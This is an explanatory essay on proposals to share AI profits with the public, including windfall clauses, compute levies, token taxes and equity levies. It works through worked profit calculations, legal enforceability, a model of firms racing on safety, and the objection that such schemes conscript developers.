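# Windfall Clauses and Compute Levies on AI Developers: How They Would Work and Whether They Amount to Conscription

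## What are windfall clauses and compute levies, and what is the conscription objection?

Windfall clauses and compute levies are proposals to transfer part of the money that companies earn from artificial intelligence (AI) to the public. A windfall clause is a company's binding commitment, made before it has any extraordinary profits, to give away a share of them if it ever makes them. A compute levy is a tax on the computing power that AI runs on. Related proposals would tax AI use or unusually high profits, or have companies pay a tax in their own shares.

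Much of the interest in these proposals comes from a worry about public finances, because governments rely largely on taxes on work. According to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, taxes on labour made up 42 percent of British government tax revenue in 2024/25, and income and payroll taxes bring in around 84 percent of US federal revenue. If AI replaces many workers, that revenue shrinks just as more people need support. Economists disagree about how likely this is. Goldman Sachs researchers cited in the same article expected unemployment to rise by only half a percentage point during the transition.

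Some American legislators want a tax ready in any case. As Osmonbekov reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), three House Democrats have proposed a tax on AI sales whose rate rises with unemployment, Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres consume, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants half the stock of the largest AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use.

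One objection to windfall clauses and compute levies is that taking the value AI generates and giving it to others conscripts the people who build AI. This objection has little to do with revenue or growth. Understanding it requires knowing who those people are and where the money goes.

### From the developer's desk to the customer

Here, a "developer" is a person who builds AI systems, such as a researcher who designs a training method or an engineer who keeps a model running. The company that employs developers is the "firm". Writing on AI policy often calls the company a "developer" too, which is confusing here because a person can be forced to work, but a company can only be forced to pay or comply.

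Take an invented company, Firm X, which trains large AI models and sells access to them. In one year its accounts look like this.

| Item | $ billion | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | 400 | Firm X |
| Computing | 180 | Owners of computing power |
| Staff pay | 40 | Developers and other employees |
| Other costs | 30 | Other suppliers |
| Profit | 150 | Investors, as dividends or as growth in the firm |

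Developers build the models for wages, and the firm owns the result. Investors put up the money before there was anything to sell, and they own what remains after costs. Many developers hold shares in their employer, so the same person can receive money from both the $40 billion and the $150 billion.

The firm's largest expense is paying the owners of the computers it uses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own the most computing power built on chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Some of these companies also build AI models, so the firm may itself own the computing power it uses.

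Customers come last in the chain, and their gain never appears in Firm X's accounts. If a customer pays $5 for work that would otherwise have cost $1,000, the firm records $5 and the customer saves $995. In May 2026, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that its own spending on Anthropic's model Claude had run as high as $10.95 million a year. It thought the price well worth paying because the work let it take business from competitors.

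Analysts disagree about who keeps most of the money. SemiAnalysis argued that AI companies had begun to capture nearly all of the gains, citing Anthropic, whose gross margin on running its models had risen within the year from 38 percent to over 70 percent. The investment company Apollo (2026) argued almost the reverse in August, saying that margins are higher the further a business is from the end user and that investors are funding upstream profits by covering downstream losses. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a gross margin on running models excludes the cost of training the next ones, so a firm can earn well on each answer it sells while losing money overall. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had a net loss of almost $42 billion in 2025, then positive adjusted operating income in the second quarter of 2026.

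Firm X therefore represents a level of success that specialist AI companies have not reached. Anthropic told investors that its annualized revenue would exceed $50 billion by the end of July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Firm X's revenue is eight times that amount.

The chain also leaves out people whom no firm pays. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), a paper on when AI profits could fund a basic income, lists contributions that AI's value may depend on, including those of users, the people whose writing and images became training data, public research and affected communities. Whether these contributions create a claim on the profits is a moral question that cannot be answered from the accounts.

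### Normal return, rent and quasi-rent

Suppose $60 billion of Firm X's $150 billion profit is the normal return, the profit investors need to make the investment worth the risk. The other $90 billion is what economists call rent, which is income above what was needed to bring about the activity that earned it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, point out that a tax on rent does not reduce efficiency, because the activity would have gone ahead anyway, while a tax on the normal return discourages investment.

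By that calculation, the other $90 billion looks like rent. But some of it may be payment for bearing risk, which Korinek and Lockwood warn may explain a high return on a risky project.

Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of ten AI start-ups, expecting nine to fail. To earn the 10 percent she wants on her $100 million, she needs $110 million from the one survivor. It pays $150 million, so $40 million is rent, or income beyond what she needed to justify investing. A tax official who looks only at the survivor would allow $11 million for the stake and an ordinary 10 percent return, and count the remaining $139 million as rent. But $99 million of that was needed to cover the nine failures. This part is quasi-rent, which is income that looks like rent once an investment has succeeded but was part of the reason for making it. Had the investor known that the state would take the whole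 $139 million, she would not have invested.

How much of Firm X's $90 billion is rent and how much is quasi-rent depends on the odds its early backers faced, and nobody can work out those odds from one year's accounts.

### The schemes

A windfall clause is a commitment by AI firms, made in advance, to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that no firm could earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The idea comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), written at the University of Oxford. They want firms to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. The amount due is set by a schedule called the windfall function, which measures a firm's profit as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) and applies a higher rate to each further slice.

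If gross world product is $120 trillion, Firm X's profit is 0.125 percent of it, just above the 0.1 percent at which O'Keefe and colleagues would have payments begin. The $120 trillion figure is close to those in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026), which gives $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026, both at market exchange rates. Adjusting for price differences between countries raises the 2026 projection to about $223 trillion and puts Firm X well below the threshold, so a clause would have to specify which measure it uses.

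A compute levy is a compulsory charge on the chips, data centres, computing time or electricity that firms use to train or run AI. Warren's proposal is a compute levy to the extent that it is based on energy use.

A token tax is a charge on the use of AI models, measured by the tokens they process or sell. A token is a unit of text or other output, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and AI firms commonly bill by the token. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper arguing for research on the idea, describes a surcharge at the point of sale. At a rate of 10 percent, an AI company that bills $1 for tokens pays the government 10 cents. The company that owns the computers would check the token count and report it. The surcharge would apply only to final consumers, with business use exempt. The House bill would charge 2 percent of the value of tokens or 3 percent of revenue from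 AI services, whichever is more, as long as unemployment stays at or below 5 percent. If all of Firm X's sales counted as AI services, it would owe at least $12 billion a year, even in a year without profit.

Public debate often confuses compute levies with token taxes. *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, predicts that governments would measure a direct tax on computing resources in tokens. But a firm that spent a year training a model and sold nothing would owe a large compute levy and no tax on tokens sold. Korinek and Lockwood accordingly classify a compute tax as a tax on capital and a token tax on final users as a tax on consumption.

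An equity levy is a tax that a company pays in shares instead of cash. Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest American AI companies and place the shares in a public fund. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. According to Newsday, Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth around $7 trillion.

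### Three ways to sort them

These proposals differ in whether the payment is promised or compelled, who legally pays, and what the payer gives up. The table also includes an excess-profits tax, which applies to profit above some benchmark, such as the normal return.

| Scheme | Promised or compelled? | Who legally pays? | What is taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Promised, then binding | The firm that signed | Money |
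| Compute levy | Compelled | The owner, user or seller of computing power | Money |
| Token tax | Compelled | The firm that sells the AI's output | Money |
| Excess-profits tax | Compelled | The firm | Money |
| Equity levy | Compelled | The firm | Shares |

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be preferable overall to a private promise. They defend the promise partly because it requires individual firms to agree, not a political majority, and partly because a firm can give money across borders, which most taxes don't allow.

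Whoever legally pays a tax may not be the one who ends up poorer. Economists call the way the burden is finally shared the tax's incidence. If the owners of computing power pay a levy and raise their prices, Firm X bears some of it. Firm X may in turn charge its customers more, hire fewer developers or leave less for its investors. By contrast, a firm that pays an equity levy by issuing new shares to a public fund loses no cash, but its existing shareholders own a smaller part of the same company.

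None of the five takes labour, as a military draft does, or output, as some taxes do. According to LPE Project, a site for scholars of law and political economy, in 1929 the US Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back into Chesapeake Bay to restore the oyster beds. The AI counterpart would be a rule requiring Firm X to run its models for the government free of charge.

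How to use the proceeds is a separate choice. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, order the options by how much control they give citizens over capital. Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash, and citizens influence the companies that generate the money only as voters. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state holds shares on citizens' behalf. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens themselves. A token tax could fund any of these, since a government can buy shares with the revenue.

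### The conscription objection

In ordinary use conscription means compulsory military service: the state picks a person, assigns a task and punishes refusal. The objection extends the word to AI-generated value. It is a reconstruction from older arguments about taxation, above all the claim of the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1974 that taxing earnings from labour is on a par with forced labour. It also relies on self-ownership, the view that each person has over their own body and labour the rights an owner has over a thing. Set out in steps, it runs:

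1. Each developer owns their own labour, so nobody may direct that labour to a purpose without the developer's consent.
2. AI-generated value is, at least in large part, the product of developers' labour.
3. To take part of the product of a person's labour for the benefit of others, without that person's consent, is to direct part of that labour to other people's purposes.
4. Windfall clauses, compute levies and the related taxes take part of AI-generated value for the benefit of others, without the developers' consent.
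5. Therefore these schemes direct part of developers' labour to purposes they did not choose, which nobody may do.

Premise 4 refers to the consent of the developers themselves, since Firm X could sign a windfall clause without asking any of its engineers. Premise 2 covers more than wages. Developers at Firm X have already received their part of the $40 billion in staff pay, but according to the objection, the $150 billion of profit is largely their product too.

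The intermediary reply is that these schemes do not tax developers, because the legal payer is always an intermediary (a firm, an investor or an owner of computing power) between the developer's work and the public treasury. Developers can still accept, refuse or leave a job, so whatever the state takes from the intermediary, it does not force anyone to work.

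## How does a windfall clause work, and how much would it raise?

A firm agrees to a windfall clause voluntarily, though its developers may not have consented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability. He argued that such AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and proposed the clause as a way for an ordinary company to follow that principle. Shareholders would keep all profit up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and humanity would share everything above it. Bostrom thought the promise would cost almost nothing, because any given firm was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling.

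The idea then went unused for several years at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. Cullen O'Keefe recalled in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), that people at the centre liked the idea but were unsure whether company directors, who owe duties to shareholders, could legally make such a promise. O'Keefe looked into the question as an intern in 2018 and concluded that directors could. He and five co-authors published their full report in 2020.

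*The Windfall Clause* replaces Bostrom's ceiling on profits with a sliding scale. A firm with $2.4 trillion of profit would give away about $251 billion under the sliding scale, compared with $1.4 trillion under Bostrom's example. It would also keep part of every extra dollar it earned, whereas a firm at Bostrom's ceiling would keep none.

### The windfall function

O'Keefe and colleagues list six properties that the windfall function, the schedule of payments, ought to have.

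| Property | What it requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can easily check what the firm owes | Clear terms prevent disputes and are easier to enforce |
| Scale-sensitivity | The amount depends on the size of the world economy | A profit that looks enormous today may look modest in a much richer world |
| Adequacy | Payments are in proportion to the problems they address | Small gifts would do little about mass unemployment or extreme inequality |
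| Pre-windfall commitment | Small payments begin before the windfall | Early payments test the system and show that the firm meant to be bound |
| Incentive alignment | Earning more always leaves the firm with more | Otherwise the firm would hold its profit down |
| Competitiveness | The firm can keep up with rivals that did not sign | Otherwise the clause would help less generous firms win |

They offer an illustrative set of rates, not a firm proposal, to show that one schedule can roughly satisfy all six. It works like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. Their example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

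| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in the slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm pays just under 10 percent of its profit, and almost all of the money comes from the third slice. The total is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

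Firm X, the hypothetical company with $150 billion of profit in a $120 trillion world economy, owes nothing on its first $120 billion. It owes 1 percent of the remaining $30 billion, which is $0.3 billion, or 0.2 percent of its total profit.

Suppose Firm X's annual profit grew sixteenfold, to $2.4 trillion, while the world economy stayed the same size. The firm would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1,080 billion and $240 billion on the last $1,200 billion. It would owe $250.8 billion a year in total, or roughly $30 per person worldwide. That could pay for a great deal of health care in poor countries, but it would be too little for a basic income.

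### What the promise costs on the day of signing

A firm that signs early is promising money it will probably never owe. To estimate the cost of that promise, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060. The firm pays $488.12 billion every year from then on if it succeeds, and nothing if it fails.

Money due in the distant future is worth less than money today, because today's money can earn a return in the meantime. The calculation takes 10 percent off the value of a payment for each year of delay. After 41 years a dollar is worth 0.9 multiplied by itself 41 times, or about 1.3 cents, so the first payment is worth about $6.5 billion in 2019. Each later payment is worth a tenth less than the one before, which makes the whole endless series worth ten times the first payment, or $64.9 billion. A 1 percent chance of owing that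 amount has an expected cost of about $649 million:

0.01 × $488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 ≈ $649 million

For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in cash that year, also in 2010 dollars. This comparison understates Gilead's giving, because the $414 million covers one year and the $649 million covers the whole commitment.

The calculation multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, but a 10 percent cost of capital normally means dividing by 1.1, which gives about $1.08 billion. That is still a small cost for a large company. The date and likelihood of a windfall matter far more. Under the original method, the expected cost would be about $17 billion if the first payment were ten years away instead of 41, and $170 billion if the chance of success were also 10 percent. The low cost therefore applies to a firm that signs when a windfall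 is both distant and unlikely.

### What Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet would owe

When the report came out, only one company earned enough to owe anything. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made about $111 billion in 2018, or 0.129 percent of gross world product. Apple came second with about $60 billion, well short of the threshold.

Several technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, have since passed it. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports a profit of $141.5 billion before tax for the year to January 2026. Microsoft made $133.7 billion after tax in the year to June 2026, according to Quartr's *Microsoft (MSFT) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and Verdict put Alphabet's profit after tax for 2025 at $132.2 billion. The clause counts profit before tax, so the amounts calculated from these after-tax figures are the minimum Microsoft and Alphabet would owe. The table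 assumes the same $120 trillion world economy as the Firm X example.

| Company | Profit | Share of gross world product | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $141.5 billion before tax | 0.118% | $215 million |
| Microsoft | $133.7 billion after tax | At least 0.111% | At least $137 million |
| Alphabet | $132.2 billion after tax | At least 0.110% | At least $122 million |

All three would also clear the threshold under the IMF's higher projection of $126.3 trillion for 2026. None would owe much, since even a company with $200 billion of pre-tax profit would owe only $800 million.

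Profits above the lower threshold are no longer extraordinary. Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, could cross it without a transformative breakthrough in AI. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models but lost money in 2025, so it would have owed nothing for that year. This is less of a problem because the 1 percent bracket is meant to give companies practice at making payments, and its rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. If Nvidia had signed, it would now be making payments small enough that a dispute over them would do little harm.

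The upper threshold, 1 percent of gross world product or $1.2 trillion, is the one that matters for how much the clause would raise. Nvidia's profit would have to grow to about eight and a half times its present level to reach it. The company's revenue more than doubled in a year, to $96.2 billion for the quarter to July (NVIDIA, 2026), but four such quarters would bring in $385 billion before costs, less than a third of the threshold.

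A larger gap is that the schedule applies to each firm separately. If ten firms each earned 0.9 percent of gross world product, their combined profit would be $10.8 trillion, and together they would owe $96 billion. A single firm with the same profit would owe about $1.93 trillion, twenty times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly worried about extreme concentration of wealth in one or a few firms, and the schedule works for that case. But if several firms share the AI market, shareholders could collect enormous profits while the public receives less than 1 percent of them.

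### What counts as profit

A firm can reduce its payment under the clause by spending more, which lowers its profit. Firm X could avoid its $0.3 billion bill by renting another $30 billion of computing time, but it wouldn't spend that much just to avoid the bill. In the 20 percent bracket, the same purchase would save $6 billion, which might persuade a firm that was already considering it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the accounting rules for later work, but note that the clause should not penalize sensible reinvestment.

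A charge on revenue would be harder to avoid in this way, but it would ignore costs, so a firm that sells a lot and still loses money would owe it despite having no windfall to share. O'Keefe and colleagues are more interested in the market value of the firm's shares, which managers cannot easily push down without angering shareholders. A charge on market value could also leave a firm owing money in a year without profit, though the firm might pay in new shares instead of cash. That would bring the clause close to a voluntary equity levy.

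The amount owed also depends on how the clause defines "profit." Nvidia's pre-tax profit includes $8.9 billion of gains on its investments in other companies, most of them presumably unrealized. Those gains account for $89 million of the $215 million it would owe. If the clause counted only operating income, the profit from Nvidia's own business, Nvidia would owe $104 million.

The amount a firm owes also depends on when it earns its profit, because the schedule applies to each year separately. A firm that earned $2.4 trillion in one year and nothing in the next would owe $250.8 billion, compared with $21.6 billion in total if it earned $1.2 trillion in each year. Accounting rules limit how far a firm can move profit between years, but basing the payment on average profit over several years would remove much of the incentive to do so.

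Large companies also reduce their taxes by booking profit in subsidiaries, often abroad. A contract can deal with this more simply than a national tax can. The clause would bind the parent company and count the worldwide profits of everything the parent controls, using the consolidated accounts that combine it with its majority-owned subsidiaries. Minority stakes are harder to cover. If a signatory owned 30 percent of a company that made a windfall profit, the signatory's consolidated accounts would not include that company's full profit, and the company itself might not have signed.

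The firm might instead sell its AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the clause would take its share and the owners would gain nothing. That works if the sale happens once the AI's full value is clear, but not if it happens early. If a firm sold its models for a gain of $500 billion in a $120 trillion economy, with no other profit that year, it would owe $3.8 billion, and the buyer could later earn trillions and owe nothing. To close this gap, the clause would have to require any buyer to take on the obligation.

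### Who enforces the promise, and who spends the money

Under the proposal, the firm makes its contract with the body that will receive the money, which O'Keefe and colleagues call the distributor. The distributor could sue if the firm did not pay. An outside institution such as the World Bank would supply the figure for gross world product, and the profit figure would come from the firm's financial statements. Setting up the distributor early would also help make the firm's promise enforceable, because courts in California and New York generally enforce a charitable promise only if someone has acted on it, and creating an organisation to receive the money would count.

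A windfall clause would be hard to enforce because any firm owing a large sum under it would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. The firm could hire better lawyers than the distributor, or pressure judges and legislators. Proposed safeguards include making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor shares in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. None of these would help much if the courts had lost their independence, as O'Keefe and colleagues more or less admit.

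They sketch three possible distributors. One is a fund run by experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would make grants wherever the evidence suggested the money would do most for human welfare. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, which is closest to Bostrom's original idea. The third would pay teams of specialists to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, with an oversight board moving money between teams according to their results.

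The choice between them depends partly on whether the aim is to do the most good or to treat everyone alike. The charity evaluator GiveWell has found some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, more cost-effective than giving cash, which favours the expert fund. But the experts would send most of the money to the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might object to getting nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest the fund could guarantee each country a minimum.

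A body with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend would attract corruption, and the public could not vote it out. The report therefore proposes that several managers from different countries approve each grant, and that no manager approve grants mainly benefiting their own country. The fund's charter could also give an independent watchdog the right to sue the managers, because charity managers in the United States usually answer only to state attorneys general, who have little reason to sue them. Ordinary people might elect some of the managers. These proposals are sketches, and they don't settle who appoints the first managers, which is the hardest political question.

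The clause gives the public a share of the profits, but the firm alone controls its AI and decides what to build, whichever body spends the money.

### Whether company law allows it

Directors of an American company must act in the company's interest, and giving away a tenth of its profit does not obviously qualify. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware law, since more major American companies are registered there than in any other state. Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule, under which judges defer to decisions that directors made in good faith, with proper information and without a personal stake. The benefit to the company can be intangible, such as public goodwill.

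Delaware courts also require a gift to be reasonable in size. They use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. Firm X's $0.3 billion payment would be well within that limit. At $2.4 trillion of profit, the payment would be 10.45 percent, slightly over the limit, and at $12 trillion it would be about 18 percent.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it, not by what the firm ends up paying. They compare the promise to stock options, which give an executive the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Earlier that year investors had valued the whole company at $100 million. The options were worth little in 2005, so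 nobody thinks the grant was unlawful, even though it looks extremely generous in hindsight.

The analogy holds for the timing of the judgment but is weaker on the purpose. Zuckerberg's options rewarded the person running the company and paid off only if the other shareholders also did well, whereas windfall payments go to people outside the company. The directors would have to show that signing brings the firm some benefit, which depends on whether it wins over employees, customers and governments.

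The argument also gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. Directors who accept a 1 percent chance of a huge bill can call it a cheap way to buy goodwill, but if they sign when a windfall is likely, they are giving away a large sum, and a court might reasonably ask what the company got for it. O'Keefe and colleagues present the clause as clearly reasonable when judged in advance, but the full report warns that courts may be readier than usual to depart from precedent with such a novel contract.

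Even if the directors were entitled to sign the clause, a shareholder might ask a court to stop the payments once the windfall arrived, as a breach of the directors' duties. O'Keefe and colleagues expect this to fail because courts rarely cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, here the distributor. A shareholder would also normally have only three years from the signing to sue, and that period would probably end before there was a windfall.

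The legal case for a windfall clause is less well supported outside the United States. Chinese company law requires firms to bear social responsibilities, which seems to favor such a clause, but O'Keefe and colleagues say none of them is an expert in that law.

### "Windfall profits should just be taxed"

A legislature could write the same schedule into its tax code. The tax would bind every firm the legislature has the power to tax, including those that would never volunteer, and elected governments would decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes are often more legitimate than private arrangements and that firms might comply with them more reliably. The clause could not block a tax, since no private contract can override one.

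Proponents defend the clause partly on timing. A firm that already has its windfall can spend some of the money on defeating a new tax, whereas a contract signed years earlier is already in force. This is a good argument for acting early, but it does not clearly favour a contract, because a legislature could also pass the tax before anyone has a windfall, when hardly any firm would expect to pay. The contract's advantage is that the firm cannot cancel it alone, while a later legislature can repeal a tax.

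The better argument for a windfall clause is that a firm can give money across borders. Most countries will have no leading AI firm to tax. Someone in Kenya who lost work to an American AI system would have no claim on the fund in Senator Sanders's bill, but could benefit from a clause that covered the whole world. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues thought a global tax on AI windfalls was politically infeasible, and the American proposals since then do not make one much more feasible.

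If a government also taxed the windfall, a firm that had signed the clause could pay twice. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest relief once the combined burden passes some reasonable limit. The ordinary US federal tax on corporate profit is 21 percent, which on $2.4 trillion comes to $504 billion, about twice what the clause would raise. If the clause gave full credit for that tax, the firm would owe nothing under the clause until its profit passed about 11 percent of gross world product. Any credit would therefore have to cover only new taxes aimed at the windfall.

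Deciding which taxes deserve a credit is even harder. O'Keefe and colleagues think a well-designed global tax should replace the clause, but not a badly designed national one, and they doubt that anyone could write that distinction into a contract in advance. They propose that the firm petition an independent international panel to decide whether a tax is good enough to replace some or all of the payment. The panel would be judging the tax policy of elected governments, with hundreds of billions of dollars a year at stake.

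## Why would a firm sign a windfall clause, and would it keep its word?

A windfall clause is voluntary, so a firm needs a reason to sign one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm probably couldn't keep a whole windfall anyway. If one company captured a large part of the world's income while millions of people lost their jobs, voters would press governments to tax or seize its profits. A firm that had already promised to share them would get some credit for it. It would also have the goodwill of employees and customers from the day it signed, perhaps decades before it owed much.

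Signing gives no protection against a later tax, so this reason is weaker than it looks. Signing might also, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, sound like a boast about becoming a huge company, which could attract ridicule and closer attention from politicians.

Safety might be a better reason. Firms racing to build powerful AI may skip precautions for fear of losing, and they would have less to fear if the winner had to share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, worked out when this effect would be large enough to make signing worthwhile.

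### A race between two firms

Their model extends one that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Firms compete to be the first to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change most of society irreversibly. Each firm has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A disaster destroys the prize for everyone. Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

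Suppose Firm X has a capability of 1.2 and its only rival, Firm Y, has 1.0. Each firm values winning without a disaster at 1, the other firm winning without a disaster at 0.5, and a disaster at 0.

If Firm X chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.6. Firm Y can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which gives it a payoff of just under 0.4. If it lets Firm X win, it gets half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it undercuts. Firm X anticipates this and chooses 0.4, the highest safety level that gives Firm Y no reason to undercut, because Firm Y then gets 0.2 either way. Firm X therefore wins the race with a 60 percent chance of disaster, although both firms would have preferred a safer race.

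### What a pledge does to the payoffs

Now suppose both firms have promised to donate part of the prize if they win. Their payoffs become:

Winner's payoff = [(1 − p) + p(1 − d)] × s

Each loser's payoff = [(1 − p)(1 − e) + p(1 − d)] × s

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The winner's safety, or the chance that there is no disaster |
| p | The share of the prize that the winner donates |
| e | How bad a firm finds a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster) |
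| d | How bad a firm finds the donations, on the same scale |

The donated part, p(1 − d), is worth the same to winners and losers. The winner is better off only by the part it keeps, so a larger pledge makes losing less bad.

If the firms pledge 70 percent of the prize and d is 0.3, a safe victory is worth 0.79 to the winner and 0.64 to the loser. Firm X can now choose full safety. Firm Y could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, but winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.8 × 0.79, or 0.632, which is less than the 0.64 it gets by losing.

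| | No clause | 10% pledge | 70% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X's safety | 0.40 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Firm X's payoff | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Firm Y's payoff | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

Both firms gain from either pledge, but the smaller pledge barely changes the risk. The illustrative schedule in *The Windfall Clause* would take only about 10 percent of a $2.4 trillion profit. Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling would take 58 percent of the same profit and raise Firm X's safety to 0.79. The case for a windfall clause as a safety measure therefore depends on pledges much larger than the schedule requires.

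### When every firm gains by joining

Ideally, firms would sign before they knew who was ahead. Bova and colleagues model this by drawing each firm's capability at random, between 0 and 2 in their main example. With two firms and e at 0.5, the average risk of disaster without a clause is 23 percent, and each firm can expect a payoff of 0.58. If both pledge the entire prize, neither has any reason to cut corners, so the risk disappears and each firm gets 1 − d. Both are better off as long as d is below about 0.42, so they can dislike the donations quite a lot and still want to sign.

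Signing becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the leader's advantage is usually smaller, so the same equations give a 45 percent risk of disaster and an expected payoff of only 0.33. Firms would sign for any d below 0.67. They would accept the clause even if they disliked the donations more than a rival's victory, because the race without it is so bad for them. Greater hostility between firms has a similar effect. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous to get firms to sign, since the negotiations might fail and leave everyone worse off.

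Once firms know each other's capabilities, they can choose a pledge that fits the actual race. A leader that would otherwise take risks gains from a suitable clause whenever d is no more than 1 ÷ (1 + s), where s is the leader's safety without a clause. For Firm X, that limit is 0.71. Its ideal pledge is the smallest one that makes full safety possible, about 68 percent of the prize. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would often be even more eager to sign at this stage, so early signatories would have no incentive to leave.

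The equations don't support that last step very well. A leader that is far enough ahead can choose full safety without any clause, so every dollar it donates is a loss. In the two-firm example this happens in 56 percent of races. If both firms had pledged the whole prize and d were 0.3, the leader would prefer no clause in 68 percent of races. With five firms the figure is 38 percent. An early clause can therefore be a good deal for every firm at signing but still leave the eventual winner, which has to pay, worse off.

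A firm could break its promise and risk being sued. In England, for example, courts usually award money for a broken contract but ignore losses they consider too speculative. If a firm sold its most promising models to an unbound buyer shortly before the windfall, a sceptical judge might decide that the windfall had never been likely and award very little. English courts also won't order a firm to carry out a promise for which it received nothing in return. A clause would be easier to enforce if it gave the firm something in exchange and made it owe a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order the handover of something unique.

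### What the model assumes

The result depends on all the competitors signing. Bova and colleagues propose a contract that takes effect only when everyone has joined, which removes a firm's temptation to let others commit their profits while it commits none. But any single firm could then block the clause by refusing to sign, and the competitors might include Chinese companies and start-ups that don't exist yet.

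The model also assumes a single race with one winner. Today several companies sell powerful AI, and a firm that reaches a breakthrough second can still earn a great deal. If that continues, firms have less to fear from losing than the model assumes, so a clause has less fear to remove. Bova and colleagues list races with several winners as a subject for later research.

Other assumptions are that precautions always slow a firm down, that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that a disaster hurts every firm equally. The last assumption makes cooperation easier, because a firm that expected its business to survive a rival's disaster would have less reason to help prevent one.

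Finally, the firms in the model know how dangerous their choices are. Real firms may disagree about the danger, and a chief executive who thinks the risk is 1 percent will give up much less to reduce it than one who thinks it is 60 percent.

### Would investors choose firms that had not signed?

A clause that reduces its signatories' profits could push investors towards their rivals. Cautious firms would then find it harder to raise money, and the least cautious firm might win. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and say that a clause that unavoidably created bad incentives might not be worth pursuing.

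They also argue that the chance of windfall profits is so small that it adds very little to a firm's present value. That may be true of Alphabet, which has advertising income, but it is less convincing for a specialist AI company whose investors are paying largely for the chance of extraordinary success. If half of such a company's value comes from the possibility of earning $2.4 trillion a year, a clause that takes a tenth of that profit lowers the company's value by about 5 percent.

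O'Keefe and colleagues mainly reply that the firm could pay in shares and give new investors a prior claim on the profits. Paying in shares makes little difference by itself, because a firm can sell new shares to raise the cash it owes, or use cash to buy back as many shares as it hands over. Investors care about how much of the future profit they will receive.

Exempting new investors from the clause would solve their problem but create a loophole. A start-up with 100 shares covered by the clause could later sell 900 exempt ones, leaving the clause with a claim on only a tenth of the profit. Requiring every competitor to sign is a cleaner solution, because investors couldn't favor a firm that hadn't signed. But it brings back the problem of a single refusal.

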